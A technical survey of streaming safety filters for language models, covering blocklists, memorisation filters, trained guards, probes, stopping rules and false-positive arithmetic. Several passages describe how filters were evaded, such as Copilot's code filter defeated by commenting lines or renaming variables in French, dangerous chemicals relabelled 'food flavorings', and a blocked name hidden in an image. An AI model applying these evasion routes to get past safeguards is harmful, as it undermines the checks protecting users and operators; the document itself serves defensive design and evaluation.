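The monitor takes about the same time for any chunk length because it reads each character once. Python's search handles each character faster but repeats much more work when chunks are short. It is faster overall with 512-character chunks, where it searches only 32 times. At 64 characters per chunk, doubling the text roughly doubled the monitor's time and quadrupled the time for repeated searching. The monitor is fast partly because it stores steps it has already worked out. Without this storage, it took 216.5 ms at 64 characters per chunk and was slower than Python's search.

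The difference hardly matters for a single reader. The times in the table are totals for a whole answer, which a model writing 50 tokens a second would need more than 80 seconds to produce. Even the slowest, 769.5 ms, covers 2,048 checks, or less than 0.4 ms each. A trained guard takes far longer, such as the 36 ms per sentence measured for SentGuard. Searching the whole prefix again is simpler and adequate for many products. The monitor is more useful on a server handling thousands of simultaneous answers that arrive in small pieces, but it needs stored state for each answer, and the operator must not change the rules partway through an answer.

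A more important point for choosing a filter is that the monitor withholds only the chunk that completes a rule, so the reader may already have part of the blocked text. In the example, the reader has received "colors color" by the time the monitor stops. If a pattern for "blue falcon" completed a rule and the phrase arrived as "the blue fal" and "con", the monitor would release the first chunk and withhold the second, so the reader would see all but the last three letters. The hold-back rule would release only "the ".

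Holding back text is not always practical with Frost's rules. If the first sentence of an answer contains "color", the filter would have to hold everything from there to the end in case "shape" appears later, which would amount to checking the whole answer before release. A reasonable compromise is to hold back partial matches of each pattern but release the text between the two patterns. This works if only the combination is objectionable, as when a common chemical's name is harmless until a particular quantity appears with it. If either half is sensitive by itself, it needs its own blocklist entry.

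### Which policies a filter can enforce by stopping

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of this approach for computer programs. A monitor that watches a program run and halts it before it does something forbidden can enforce only policies called safety properties. Any violation of such a policy happens at a definite moment in the run, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

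A ban on the phrase "blue falcon" is a safety property, because once the phrase is in the answer, no later text can remove it. A filter that stops the output just before the phrase's last letter therefore enforces the ban exactly. A ban on the whole word "shape" is harder to enforce, because the next letter could be an "s", and "shapes" is allowed. Frost's monitor avoids this problem by treating the end of a chunk as the end of the text. This gives a definite point at which to stop, but what gets blocked then depends partly on where the chunks end.

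A rule may require any answer about a medicine to include a warning to consult a doctor. An unfinished answer cannot break this rule, because the warning may still come, and stopping the answer does not add a missing warning. A filter can enforce the rule only by holding the whole answer until it is finished or by adding the warning itself. The theory of "edit automata" covers monitors that can suppress or insert text. Policies that depend on context are difficult for a similar reason. A filter that stops at a threatening message is predicting that no later text would have made the message acceptable.

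Schneider's result assumes that the monitor can prevent every action it watches. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, drops this assumption and distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. In streaming, a filter that checks text only after release can only observe it, so it cannot enforce even the simple ban on "blue falcon".

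### Lists of protected text

A blocklist can also contain whole documents that a model might have memorised, such as books, lyrics or program code. Such a list may have billions of entries, too many for a tree of phrases, and the filter should not block every short expression that occurs in a book. Filters for protected text therefore usually look for long exact overlaps.

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built an early filter of this kind, MemFree, in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. It stops a model from reproducing any ten-token run on a list taken from its training data. Before accepting a token, MemFree checks the run formed by that token and the nine before it. If that run is listed, the filter sets the token's probability to zero and the sampling step picks another. Like vLLM, MemFree bans only the last token of a listed run,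 but its list is much longer.

The researchers stored the list in a Bloom filter to make it small enough to search. A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at zero. To add a ten-token run, the program uses several functions to convert the run into positions in the row, then sets the bits at those positions to one. To look up a run, it computes the positions again. If any of those bits is zero, the run was never added. If all are one, it probably was, but other runs may have set the same bits. The program therefore catches every run on the list, but occasionally blocks a run that the researchers didn't add.

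For the Pile, a public training set of about 800 gigabytes, the filter took up 40.5 gigabytes when it included every ten-token run. The researchers reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out runs that were not repeated often enough, since models mostly memorise text they have seen many times. The ten-token length is also a compromise, because shorter runs would block many common phrases and longer ones would let more copying through. The researchers note that the filter still blocks some ordinary expressions at this length.

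They tested MemFree on four versions of GPT-Neo, an open model trained on the Pile. Each version received 50 tokens from a training document and wrote the next 50. MemFree stopped exact copying of the listed runs and made the continuations much less like the originals on average, but some remained close enough that a person would call them copies. The filter forced the model to change a token about once every ten, and the model made minimal changes, such as writing "&" for "and", misspelling a word or altering the punctuation. After each change, the last ten tokens no longer matched anything on the list, so the model could go back to copying. In 0.16% of cases, the continuation was noticeably closer to the original than it was without the filter.

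The researchers found the same weakness in GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that suggests program code. In 2022 GitHub gave users an option to block suggestions matching public code. The filter looked for overlaps of roughly 150 characters, although GitHub had not published exactly how it worked. The researchers asked Copilot to complete a famous function from the video game *Quake* that calculates an inverse square root. With the option on, Copilot stopped partway through. It wrote out the complete function when they put a "#" in front of each line, as if the code were a comment, and also when they translated the variable names into French.

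Text could get past the filter even when nobody was trying to evade it. When the researchers gave Copilot the beginnings of widely copied files, it sometimes reproduced the rest with a different capital letter, a small mistake or altered spacing, and the filter did not block it. They told GitHub and OpenAI before publishing, so the product may well have changed since.

A looser match would catch more of these copies, but how loose to make it is hard to decide. Ippolito and colleagues counted a continuation as copied if its wording overlapped with the original by more than a chosen amount, and found up to twice as many memorised passages. They warn that this threshold, which they chose by looking at examples, probably misses some copies and wrongly counts other passages, such as standard legal wording. No comparison of strings will catch a paraphrase, or a passage that the model has encoded,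 for example by writing it backwards.

### Blocking too much

String matching also stops text that nobody meant to forbid. In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". When people asked who he was, ChatGPT began an answer, stopped partway, removed the text already on the screen and showed an error message, according to an account in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures.

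404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) added Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names worked normally through OpenAI's API, which suggests that the block was part of the ChatGPT product and that the model itself could write the names.

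OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block. The company did not tell Ars Technica why it had blocked the other names. Ars Technica suspects it did so because ChatGPT had invented damaging claims about some of these people. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT falsely stated that he had been in prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. OpenAI settled the matter by agreeing to filter out the false statements.

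If that explanation is right, the filter blocked much more than it needed to. Hood objected to particular false claims about him, but a string match on "Brian Hood" also blocks true statements about him and any statement about someone else with the same name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer.

A name on a blocklist also gives other people a way to interrupt the model. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in barely legible letters in a picture of a maths problem. ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture, and a user who hadn't noticed the letters would not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could probably keep ChatGPT from reading a page in the same way, by including one of the forbidden names in its text.

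## Training a classifier to judge unfinished text

A blocklist cannot distinguish a warning about a scam from an attempted scam. Policies that depend on meaning need a guard trained on labelled examples, and developers have mostly trained guards on finished answers with one label each. When such a guard screens a stream, it classifies a partial answer as if it were complete. Li and colleagues attribute ordinary classifiers' lower accuracy on prefixes to this mismatch.

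The mismatch can cause a guard to block harmless text or miss harmful text. Finished answers rarely stop mid-sentence, so the guard's training data contains few fragments such as "how to overdose", an example from *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The guard may block the text at "overdose" even though the passage is about prevention. It can also miss harm that is only partly written, and Li and colleagues expected it to stop harmful answers late. Training on prefixes should help with both problems, but each prefix then needs a label, and researchers disagree about what that label should be.

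### Scoring every prefix in one pass

Most guards built for streaming are small language models. A language model reads text from left to right. For each token, it computes a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that summarises the text so far. The hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so later text cannot change it. The guard can therefore reuse its earlier computations and process only the latest token.

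Classifiers in the BERT family process text in both directions, so each new token can change the hidden states of all the earlier ones, and the classifier has to process the whole text again. Checking a 600-token answer after every token would require processing 1 + 2 + … + 600 = 180,300 tokens, compared with 600 for a left-to-right classifier.

A small output layer, or head, turns each hidden state into a score. It multiplies every number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

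p<sub>t</sub> = σ(w · h<sub>t</sub> + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

Here h<sub>t</sub> is the hidden state after token t, w is the vector of weights, and b is a constant. The total inside the brackets is the logit. Logits of −3, 0 and 3 give probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. HaloGuard 2.0 has such a head on a model with 0.8 billion parameters, and StreamGuard has one on models with 1 to 8 billion.

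The guard also needs the user's request as input. Lenin and colleagues give the example of "Sure, here is the recipe", which may be harmless or dangerous depending on the request. HaloGuard 2.0 reads the request first and then scores only the tokens of the answer. Anthropic's first streaming guard, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), read only the answer, and a separate guard handled the request.

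Attackers later exploited the separation between the guard that read requests and the guard that read answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes users who told the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless on its own. Others scattered a forbidden question across some code and asked the model to reassemble it. The researchers replaced the request guard with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request, and dropped the guard that saw only answers. Paid testers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 with the older system. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few to measure it well.

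Another design uses a small classifier, called a probe, to score the hidden states that the model already computes for each token as it writes the answer. This adds almost no computation because no separate model has to read the text, but the probe works only with the model it was trained on.

### One harmful answer under each labelling scheme

Suppose a user asks how to read a neighbour's email, and the model replies, "Email accounts are usually well protected. To get into hers, guess her security answers. Good luck!" The answer as a whole breaks the policy. The table gives the labels a guard would learn from under six schemes. A label of 1 means certain harm. StreamGuard's figures are invented for the example.

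| Guard | "Email accounts are usually well protected." | "To get into hers," | "guess her security answers." | "Good luck!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | harmful | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Streaming Content Monitor | harmless | only "get" harmful | "guess", "security" and "answers" harmful | harmless |
| StreamGuard | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
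| HaloGuard 2.0 | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| NExT-Guard | no token label | no token label | no token label | no token label |

Sharma and colleagues give every prefix the label of the finished answer. The training loss sums a penalty over all the prefixes. The penalty for each prefix is −log p if the finished answer is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, where p is the guard's score. A smaller term maintains the guard's ability to predict the next token.

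This scheme doesn't require finding where an answer turns harmful, but it labels harmless openings as harmful. If ten training answers begin with the sentence about email accounts and four of them turn harmful, the total penalty is lowest when the guard gives that sentence a score of 0.4. That is a reasonable forecast, but it depends on the training set. If harmful answers were much more common in the training set than in real traffic, the guard would score ordinary openings too high.

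The researchers also adapted the training to the fact that a filter cannot undo a decision to stop, so only the highest score so far matters in use. Training on that maximum from the beginning was unstable because a single token in each answer then determined what the guard learned. They therefore started by training on the separate score for each prefix and shifted gradually to the running maximum over the first three-quarters of training.

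Anthropic tested the guards on its own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using them to screen requests and answers for chemical weapons content. The guarded model blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without the guards. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 ordinary conversations. Paid testers had spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking an earlier prototype, and none found a method that worked on all ten target questions. But that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable in practice.

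**The first unsafe token.** Qwen3Guard-Stream learns to recognise the point at which an answer becomes unsafe. Lenin and colleagues describe how Alibaba's Qwen team found that point in its training answers. A language model wrote several continuations of every prefix, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, a guard for complete answers, judged them. The team took the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe as the candidate, and another language model had to confirm it. In the example, most continuations may already be unsafe after "To get into hers,", but a confirming model that looks for explicit harm would probably reject that point and accept "guess".

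The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the 1.19 million examples used to train Qwen3Guard-Gen. Models with safety training seldom write harmful answers, so the team used models without it to generate them. It also paired requests with similar wording, such as one for making a bomb and one for making a cake, to stop the guard from treating "how to make" as a sign of danger. Several Qwen models voted on the labels, which include a middle level for disputed text. The resulting labels had an F1 above 90% against human labels on a small validation set, though the guard would still learn any errors that the models share.

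Li and colleagues trained their Streaming Content Monitor on FineHarm, a dataset they built of about 29,000 pairs of request and answer, with harmful words marked. They first tried to find these words by comparing the word probabilities of a censored and an uncensored model, and then by asking a strong language model to mark them, but neither method gave sensible labels. Instead, they had a language model label each sentence, then marked all the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful and left words such as "to" and "her" unmarked.

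In FineHarm's harmful answers to harmful requests, only 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words are labelled harmful. A scheme that marks every prefix of those answers as harmful therefore mislabels a lot of harmless text. But the rule for labelling words is also crude. "Security" is no more harmful than "her" in the example, and a guard trained on such labels may learn to treat the word "security" itself as a sign of harm.

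The monitor's training combines three penalties:

L = α × L<sub>tok</sub> + (1 − α) × L<sub>hol</sub> + β × L<sub>logic</sub>

L<sub>tok</sub> covers errors on single tokens and L<sub>hol</sub> errors on the complete answer, while α and β set the balance. The third penalty makes the two kinds of verdict agree. If the guard considers the answer harmful, at least one token should look harmful too:

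L<sub>logic</sub> = −log(1 − c<sub>hol</sub> + c<sub>hol</sub> × c<sub>tok</sub>)

Here c<sub>hol</sub> is the score for the answer and c<sub>tok</sub> is the highest score of any token. If the answer scores 0.9 and no token scores above 0.2, the penalty is 1.27. If one token scores 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.05. The formula barely penalizes the reverse mismatch. When the answer scores 0.1 but one token scores 0.9, the penalty is 0.01, so the guard has to learn from the token labels alone not to raise false alarms in acceptable answers. After training, the developers remove the part that scores complete answers.

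On FineHarm's test answers, the monitor reached a macro F1 above 95% after reading an average of 18% of the tokens. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran it on three other sets of answers and measured an average F1 of 74.5%, slightly below the 77.0% of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. Their F1 covers only unsafe answers, so it is not quite the same measure as macro F1, but the gap between 95% and 74.5% is large enough to suggest that the monitor learned some patterns specific to FineHarm.

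**Expected harm.** Kavumba and colleagues do not try to find an onset. StreamGuard's label for a prefix is the average harmfulness of the ways in which the answer might continue:

v<sub>t</sub> = (1/M) × (O<sub>1</sub> + O<sub>2</sub> + … + O<sub>M</sub>)

M is the number of sampled continuations, and O<sub>m</sub> is a judge's score, between 0 and 1, for the answer completed with continuation m. The researchers used M = 16, with four continuations from each of four models. Suppose eleven continuations of "To get into hers," score 1, two score 0.5 and three score 0. The label for this partial answer is then (11 + 1 + 0) / 16 = 0.75. Only the finished answer gets a fixed label of 0 or 1.

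With unlimited data, the whole-answer labels of Sharma and colleagues would lead to much the same forecast, because each prefix would appear many times and the guard would learn how often it ends badly. In practice, a long prefix appears in the training data once, with one ending, so StreamGuard bases each label on sixteen continuations instead. Labelling every token of a 200-token answer would require 3,200 continuations, so in longer answers StreamGuard labels the beginning densely and the rest sparsely. The labels also depend on which models write the continuations, because a model that usually refuses makes dangerous prefixes look safe.

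Labels are easier to reuse when they are attached to text rather than to one model's tokens. When the researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 on the same labels, it scored 81.3% on their tests, compared with 80.2% for the Llama model of that size. One weakness is that the labels were based on Qwen3Guard's verdicts, so StreamGuard may have learned the mistakes of the guard family it was later compared with.

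Lenin and colleagues wrote part of HaloGuard 2.0's training data so that they knew where the harm began. The label is "safe" before that point and "unsafe" from it onward, and tokens near it count more in training. In their first 478,532 answers, 98% of the unsafe ones were harmful from the first token, so the guard learned little about timing and tended to judge the request instead. The researchers then added 106,043 answers that targeted its mistakes, and about half of the unsafe ones begin harmlessly.

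The released guard's weights are the average of those before and after this correction. Its average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%, with 38% fewer false positives. The researchers searched for the best decision rule on the same test sets they used for scoring, which tends to inflate the score. When they instead chose the rule on one half of the data and scored the other half, F1 was still 83.3%.

**No token labels.** Fang and colleagues argue that a guard for complete answers already notices danger as it reads, and that one only has to find the signal. Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one token. Some features correspond to recognisable ideas, such as violence. The researchers ran safe and unsafe answers through the guard, noted the highest value that each feature reached in each answer, and ranked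 the features by:

s = (average in unsafe answers − average in safe answers) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature that averages 0.8 in unsafe answers and 0.2 in safe ones, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both, gets s = 1. NExT-Guard typically keeps the top 32 features. During streaming, it multiplies each feature's value at the current token by the feature's s and adds the results. If the sum crosses a threshold, the filter stops the answer.

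NExT-Guard averaged 84.3% on the three sets of answers, against 77.0% for the best competing streaming guard. Almost all of this lead comes from SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and the best competitor 63.7%. On the other two sets it averaged 82.1%, below the 83.7% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4-billion-parameter version. The researchers chose the features using examples from public benchmarks, so NExT-Guard may have adapted to SafeRLHF's criteria for unsafe text. Still, choosing 32 features takes far less work than labelling tokens, and nearly equal results on the other two sets are respectable for a method that needs only one label per answer.

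### How the guards compare

For three of these guards, the developers report F1 scores on the same six English test sets. The Qwen team counts disputed text as unsafe in its scores for Qwen3Guard.

| Guard | Parameters | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, reading complete answers | 8 billion | 83.6% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 83.6% |
| StreamGuard | 8 billion | 81.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 81.0% |
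| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 8 billion | 80.4% |

The streaming guards score within about three points of one another, and the larger Qwen3Guard-Stream does slightly worse than the smaller one. Differences of this size could come from how closely a guard's policy matches the test labels. StreamGuard also trained on the training portions of three of the six collections, an advantage HaloGuard's English version did not have. The table therefore gives no strong reason to prefer forecasting harm to detecting its onset. HaloGuard's gain from its second set of answers is better evidence because the model and the tests stayed the same. It suggests that training on answers that turn harmful partway through improves a guard more than making it larger does.

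### Probes on the generating model

Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe, a single layer of weights like the head described above, on the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4. They had only whole-answer labels, and they did not want harmless openings to score 0.5 just because half of the answers that shared them turned out badly. So they changed how much each position counts in training:

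weight of position t = e<sup>z<sub>t</sub>/τ</sup> / (sum of e<sup>z/τ</sup> over all positions)

Here z<sub>t</sub> is the logit at position t, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and τ is a constant set to 1. A position with a logit of −3 has about 1/400 of the weight of one with a logit of 3. The probe can therefore score the opening of a harmful answer as harmless with almost no penalty, as long as it flags the answer somewhere. In a harmless answer, a confident flag gets a large weight and a large penalty. The averaging keeps a single odd token from triggering a flag.

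The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, after setting every guard to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the public WildChat dataset. When the probe read all the model's layers, about 1.4% of attacks got past it. This nearly matched a guard made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a full language model, although the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the two guards' logits worked better than using either guard alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the averaging weights using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well.

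Anthropic's production design uses the probe to score every exchange. When the score crosses a threshold, which happened for about 5.5% of traffic, the Haiku guard also scores the exchange and the system combines the two scores. The table compares this design with three others the company tested. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that, on more than five of eight forbidden questions, extracts at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

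| Design | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guards for request and answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One guard reading both | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Small guard, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and guard together | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is very large and hard to doubt, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, and at the rate in the first row they would have found about four. The attackers' questions, their rewards and the protected model also changed between tests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. However, their table shows that most of this improvement came before the probe was added,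 and that two designs that cost less to build refused slightly less often.

*AERIC* (2026) describes an even smaller monitor, meant to catch harmful text that contains no alarming words, such as calm but dangerous medical advice. It compresses the generating model's hidden state to 128 numbers and computes three scores from them. The first estimates whether harm is about to begin. In the email example, its training label would be "yes" at the word "guess" and just before it, and "no" everywhere else, including afterwards. The second score, which the monitor subtracts, detects signs of a safe answer, such as a refusal or an attempt to calm someone down. The third measures whether the answer is moving in the direction that separated unsafe from safe replies to the same request in training. Each score has 128 weights and a constant, so the monitor has only 387 trainable values, although the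 compression step stores about 1.6 million fixed ones for the open model Qwen3-8B.

The developers compared AERIC with Qwen3Guard-Stream using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. On DiaSafety, a set of conversations in which the harm depends on context, AERIC scored 0.71 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 0.68. On a set of harmful advice, they scored 0.86 and 0.82. The margins of error overlap in both cases. Neither guard is good at judging the DiaSafety conversations, and a filter that relied only on either guard's scores would make many mistakes on them.

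In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use the hidden states after an answer's first token to try to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. They select the dimensions most closely linked to harm in each layer, group those that rise and fall together, and pass the group averages to a small classifier. Across five test sets and two generating models, *ForeSight* had the best F1 in nine of ten comparisons, even though the general-purpose guards it was compared with had seen ten tokens. But when the researchers trained it on one set and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell to between 42% and 59% for answers from Llama 3.1.

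Its highest score, 83%, is also weak evidence. The published accuracy and F1 figures are consistent with a test set of 94 answers in which the classifier caught the only harmful answer and wrongly flagged one harmless answer. The researchers had also dropped every answer on which their three judges disagreed, and these were probably the hardest. A forecast made at the first token can help decide which answers to monitor more closely, but it cannot locate where harmful text begins or detect that an answer changes course later.

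### A second opinion on flagged text

*FreoStream* uses a reasoning step, rather than a larger guard, as a second check on the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream. When the guard flags a token, the same model, with extra trained weights, writes a short prediction of how the answer will continue, reasons about the text and gives a second verdict. The filter blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The generating model keeps writing during the second check, so any block takes effect only after a delay.

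On four collections of sensitive but acceptable requests, this reduced the average rate of wrongly blocked answers from 28.4% to 7.2%. Without the reasoning step the rate was 28.7%, so the step accounts for the whole improvement. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly blocked 11.4%, so using it instead would have achieved much of the same improvement. The developers also retrained the underlying guard, and the share of successful attacks fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. GPT-5 judged both kinds of error.

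### Answers longer than the guard can read

Every guard has a limit on how much text it can process at once. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, cut off the exchanges in their probe experiments at 20,000 tokens. If a filter restarts the guard when it reaches its limit, the guard has no context for the next few sentences.

Two overlapping windows avoid this. Suppose a guard can process the request and 4,000 tokens of the answer. Each window starts with the request. The first then covers tokens 1 to 4,000 of the answer, and the second covers 2,001 to 6,000. When the first window is full, the filter switches to the second, which already has 2,000 tokens of context, and opens a third at token 4,001. The filter always acts on the score from the older of the two open windows. From token 2,001 onward the guard processes every token twice, which roughly doubles the computation. A filter could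 act on the higher of the two scores instead, which would catch more harm but also raise more false alarms. Like overlapping chunks, overlapping windows can still leave out a warning or disclaimer from much earlier in the answer.

### What the guards cost to run

A guard keeps pace if it scores tokens at least as fast as the model generates them, so Kavumba and colleagues compare StreamGuard's decision time with the generating model's time per token. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 takes 0.37 milliseconds per token per stream on one H100, a high-end Nvidia processor, when screening 64 answers at once. This adds up to 0.22 seconds of computing for a 600-token answer.

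The figure appears to be the processor's time divided among the 64 streams. If so, scoring one new token in every stream takes about 24 milliseconds. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces one every 20 milliseconds, so the guard would slowly fall behind unless it scored two or more tokens at a time. An operator with many simultaneous readers should test the guard at full load, because this delay would not show up in a test of a single stream.

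Sharma and colleagues estimate that their two guards added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The 3.5 in the table for Anthropic's later design is a percentage of the older guards' cost, not the model's. If those older guards cost about as much as the ones Sharma and colleagues measured, the new design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. This estimate is rough because the two papers measured different guards. The updated large guard on its own cost a third as much as its predecessor, so part of the saving came from newer models and better engineering.

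The probe itself adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. *AERIC* reports that on 63 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, its monitor increased the average response time by 2.3%, and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream increased it by 79%. WildGuard, which is built for complete answers and was rerun as the text grew, increased it by 217%.

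## Deciding when to stop, and measuring whether the filter stops in time

When a guard scores every token, the filter needs a rule for deciding from those scores when to stop. Suppose the first seven tokens of an answer score 0.10, 0.72, 0.30, 0.75, 0.40, 0.98 and 0.80, and the filter holds each token until the guard has scored it. The reader may see one token of this answer or six, depending on the rule.

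### Four rules for the same scores

| Rule | Stops at | Scores that trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| One score of at least 0.70 | token 2 | 0.72 |
| Two scores of at least 0.70, anywhere in the answer | token 4 | 0.72 and 0.75 |
| Two scores of at least 0.70 in a row | token 7 | 0.98 and 0.80 |
| One score of at least 0.975, or two of at least 0.70 in a row | token 6 | 0.98 |

Stopping at the first score above a threshold is the fastest rule, but a single false alarm will end an acceptable answer. If a guard mistakenly gives a high score to one harmless token in a thousand, at random, an acceptable answer of 600 tokens has a 45% chance of containing at least one such score, a 12% chance of containing at least two, and only about a 0.06% chance of containing two in a row. In practice these differences are smaller, because neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, and a guard that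 wrongly gives one a high score will often do the same for the next.

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor stops an answer after flagging k tokens as harmful, wherever they appear. As they raised k, precision rose from about 84% to 98% and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. They suggest a low k for children's products and a higher one for customer service, where false stops do more damage to the product. The count never goes down, so misfires accumulate in long answers. At the misfire rate above, an acceptable answer of 6,000 tokens has a 98% chance of reaching a count of two. Counting only the flags in the last few hundred tokens would avoid this.

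Requiring two high scores in a row keeps the filter from stopping on an isolated spike, but delays stopping by one token. Qwen3Guard-Stream uses this rule, as did Kavumba and colleagues when they tested StreamGuard on answers. In the example, though, the filter would wait for another token even after a score of 0.98. Lenin and colleagues therefore let HaloGuard 2.0 also stop on a single score of 0.975 or higher. They intend the single-score rule to catch answers that comply at once, such as "Sure. Step 1:", and the two-score rule to catch answers that become harmful gradually.

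Developers should choose the thresholds using answers that aren't in the final test. Lenin and colleagues kept one pair of thresholds for all six of their test sets, because the kind of request isn't known in advance in live use. They found that tuning the thresholds separately for each set inflates average F1 by about three points, which is as large as the differences between most of the streaming guards compared in the previous section.

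### Very short answers

Requiring a longer run of high scores suppresses more stray scores, but it makes some harmful answers impossible to stop. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner, and the model answers "Yes." That answer is only a word and a full stop, so a rule that needs three high scores can never stop it, however high the guard's scores are.

For this reason, when Lenin and colleagues chose a rule for their English guard, they considered only those that could stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. They warn that average F1 hides failures on such short answers, since most test sets contain very few of them and a rule that needs a long run of high scores can do well without ever catching one. Their own multilingual guard stops only after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot flag an answer of one or two tokens.

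### Keeping the verdict

HaloGuard 2.0 also latches its verdict. Once the scores meet the rule, the answer stays "unsafe" whatever text follows. The latch matters only if the model keeps writing after that, for example because the filter checks text after release. Suppose tokens 8 to 20 in the example all score 0.05. Without a latch, the filter could return to "safe" even though the reader already has the harmful tokens. An attacker could cause this by telling the model to end every answer with a paragraph of harmless text.

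With a latch, a single false alarm at any point blocks an acceptable answer. *SentGuard* reports that the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Gen, which was built for complete answers, had an F1 of 95.3% on the StreamSafe set when it read each answer once. When it checked the text as it grew, it flagged 45.4% of the acceptable answers at some point. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is the same size but was trained on partial text, flagged 12.6%. Some of this gap comes from the difference in training, but a guard that performs very well on complete answers can still be unusable with a latch.

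A latched answer also stays flagged when the next sentence explains that a threatening message was an example of a common scam. A filter that holds text before release can let the guard read another sentence before it latches, because the reader hasn't seen the message yet. If the filter releases text immediately, waiting for that sentence can lengthen a leak, but stopping without it may be a false stop.

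### What rarity does to a good guard

As the calculation for HaloGuard 2.0 showed earlier, most of a guard's stops can be mistaken when harmful answers are rare. How many are mistaken depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Take a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a guard with 95% recall:

| False-positive rate | Harmful answers stopped | Acceptable answers stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
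|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

The last column is the guard's precision, which depends on the recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share of answers that are harmful, h:

precision = (r × h) / (r × h + f × (1 − h))

With a false-positive rate of 1%, perfect recall would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. For about half of the stops to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be roughly as low as the share of harmful answers, which is 0.1% here.

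Harmful answers can be uncommon even when many requests are harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on about 6,000 requests. More than half of the requests were labelled "malicious", but only 3.66% of the 41,944 answers were harmful. The labels came from a language model, which agreed with each of two human annotators on 93% to 95% of a sample. Ordinary users send far fewer malicious requests than this, so the share of harmful answers in a normal product is probably much lower.

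The best classifier Mishra and colleagues trained was a version of Meta's Llama Guard 3. On their test answers it had a recall of 88% and a precision of 75%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 1.1%. If harmful answers were as rare as in the table, its precision would be less than 8%. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens when the classifier flags an answer. Interrupting 1% of all acceptable answers would annoy many users, but a first check that uses little compute can have low precision if it only triggers a better guard, as in Anthropic's production design.

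### Hard test sets and ordinary traffic

The false-positive rate in this calculation must be measured on the traffic that the filter will screen. HaloGuard 2.0 wrongly flags 14.3% of the acceptable answers in its six test sets combined, ranging from zero on HarmBench to 27% on Aegis 2.0. If 14.3% applied to the million answers above, the guard would stop more than 140,000 acceptable ones. But these sets concentrate on sensitive topics, and the guard may rarely flag acceptable answers about recipes or spreadsheet formulas.

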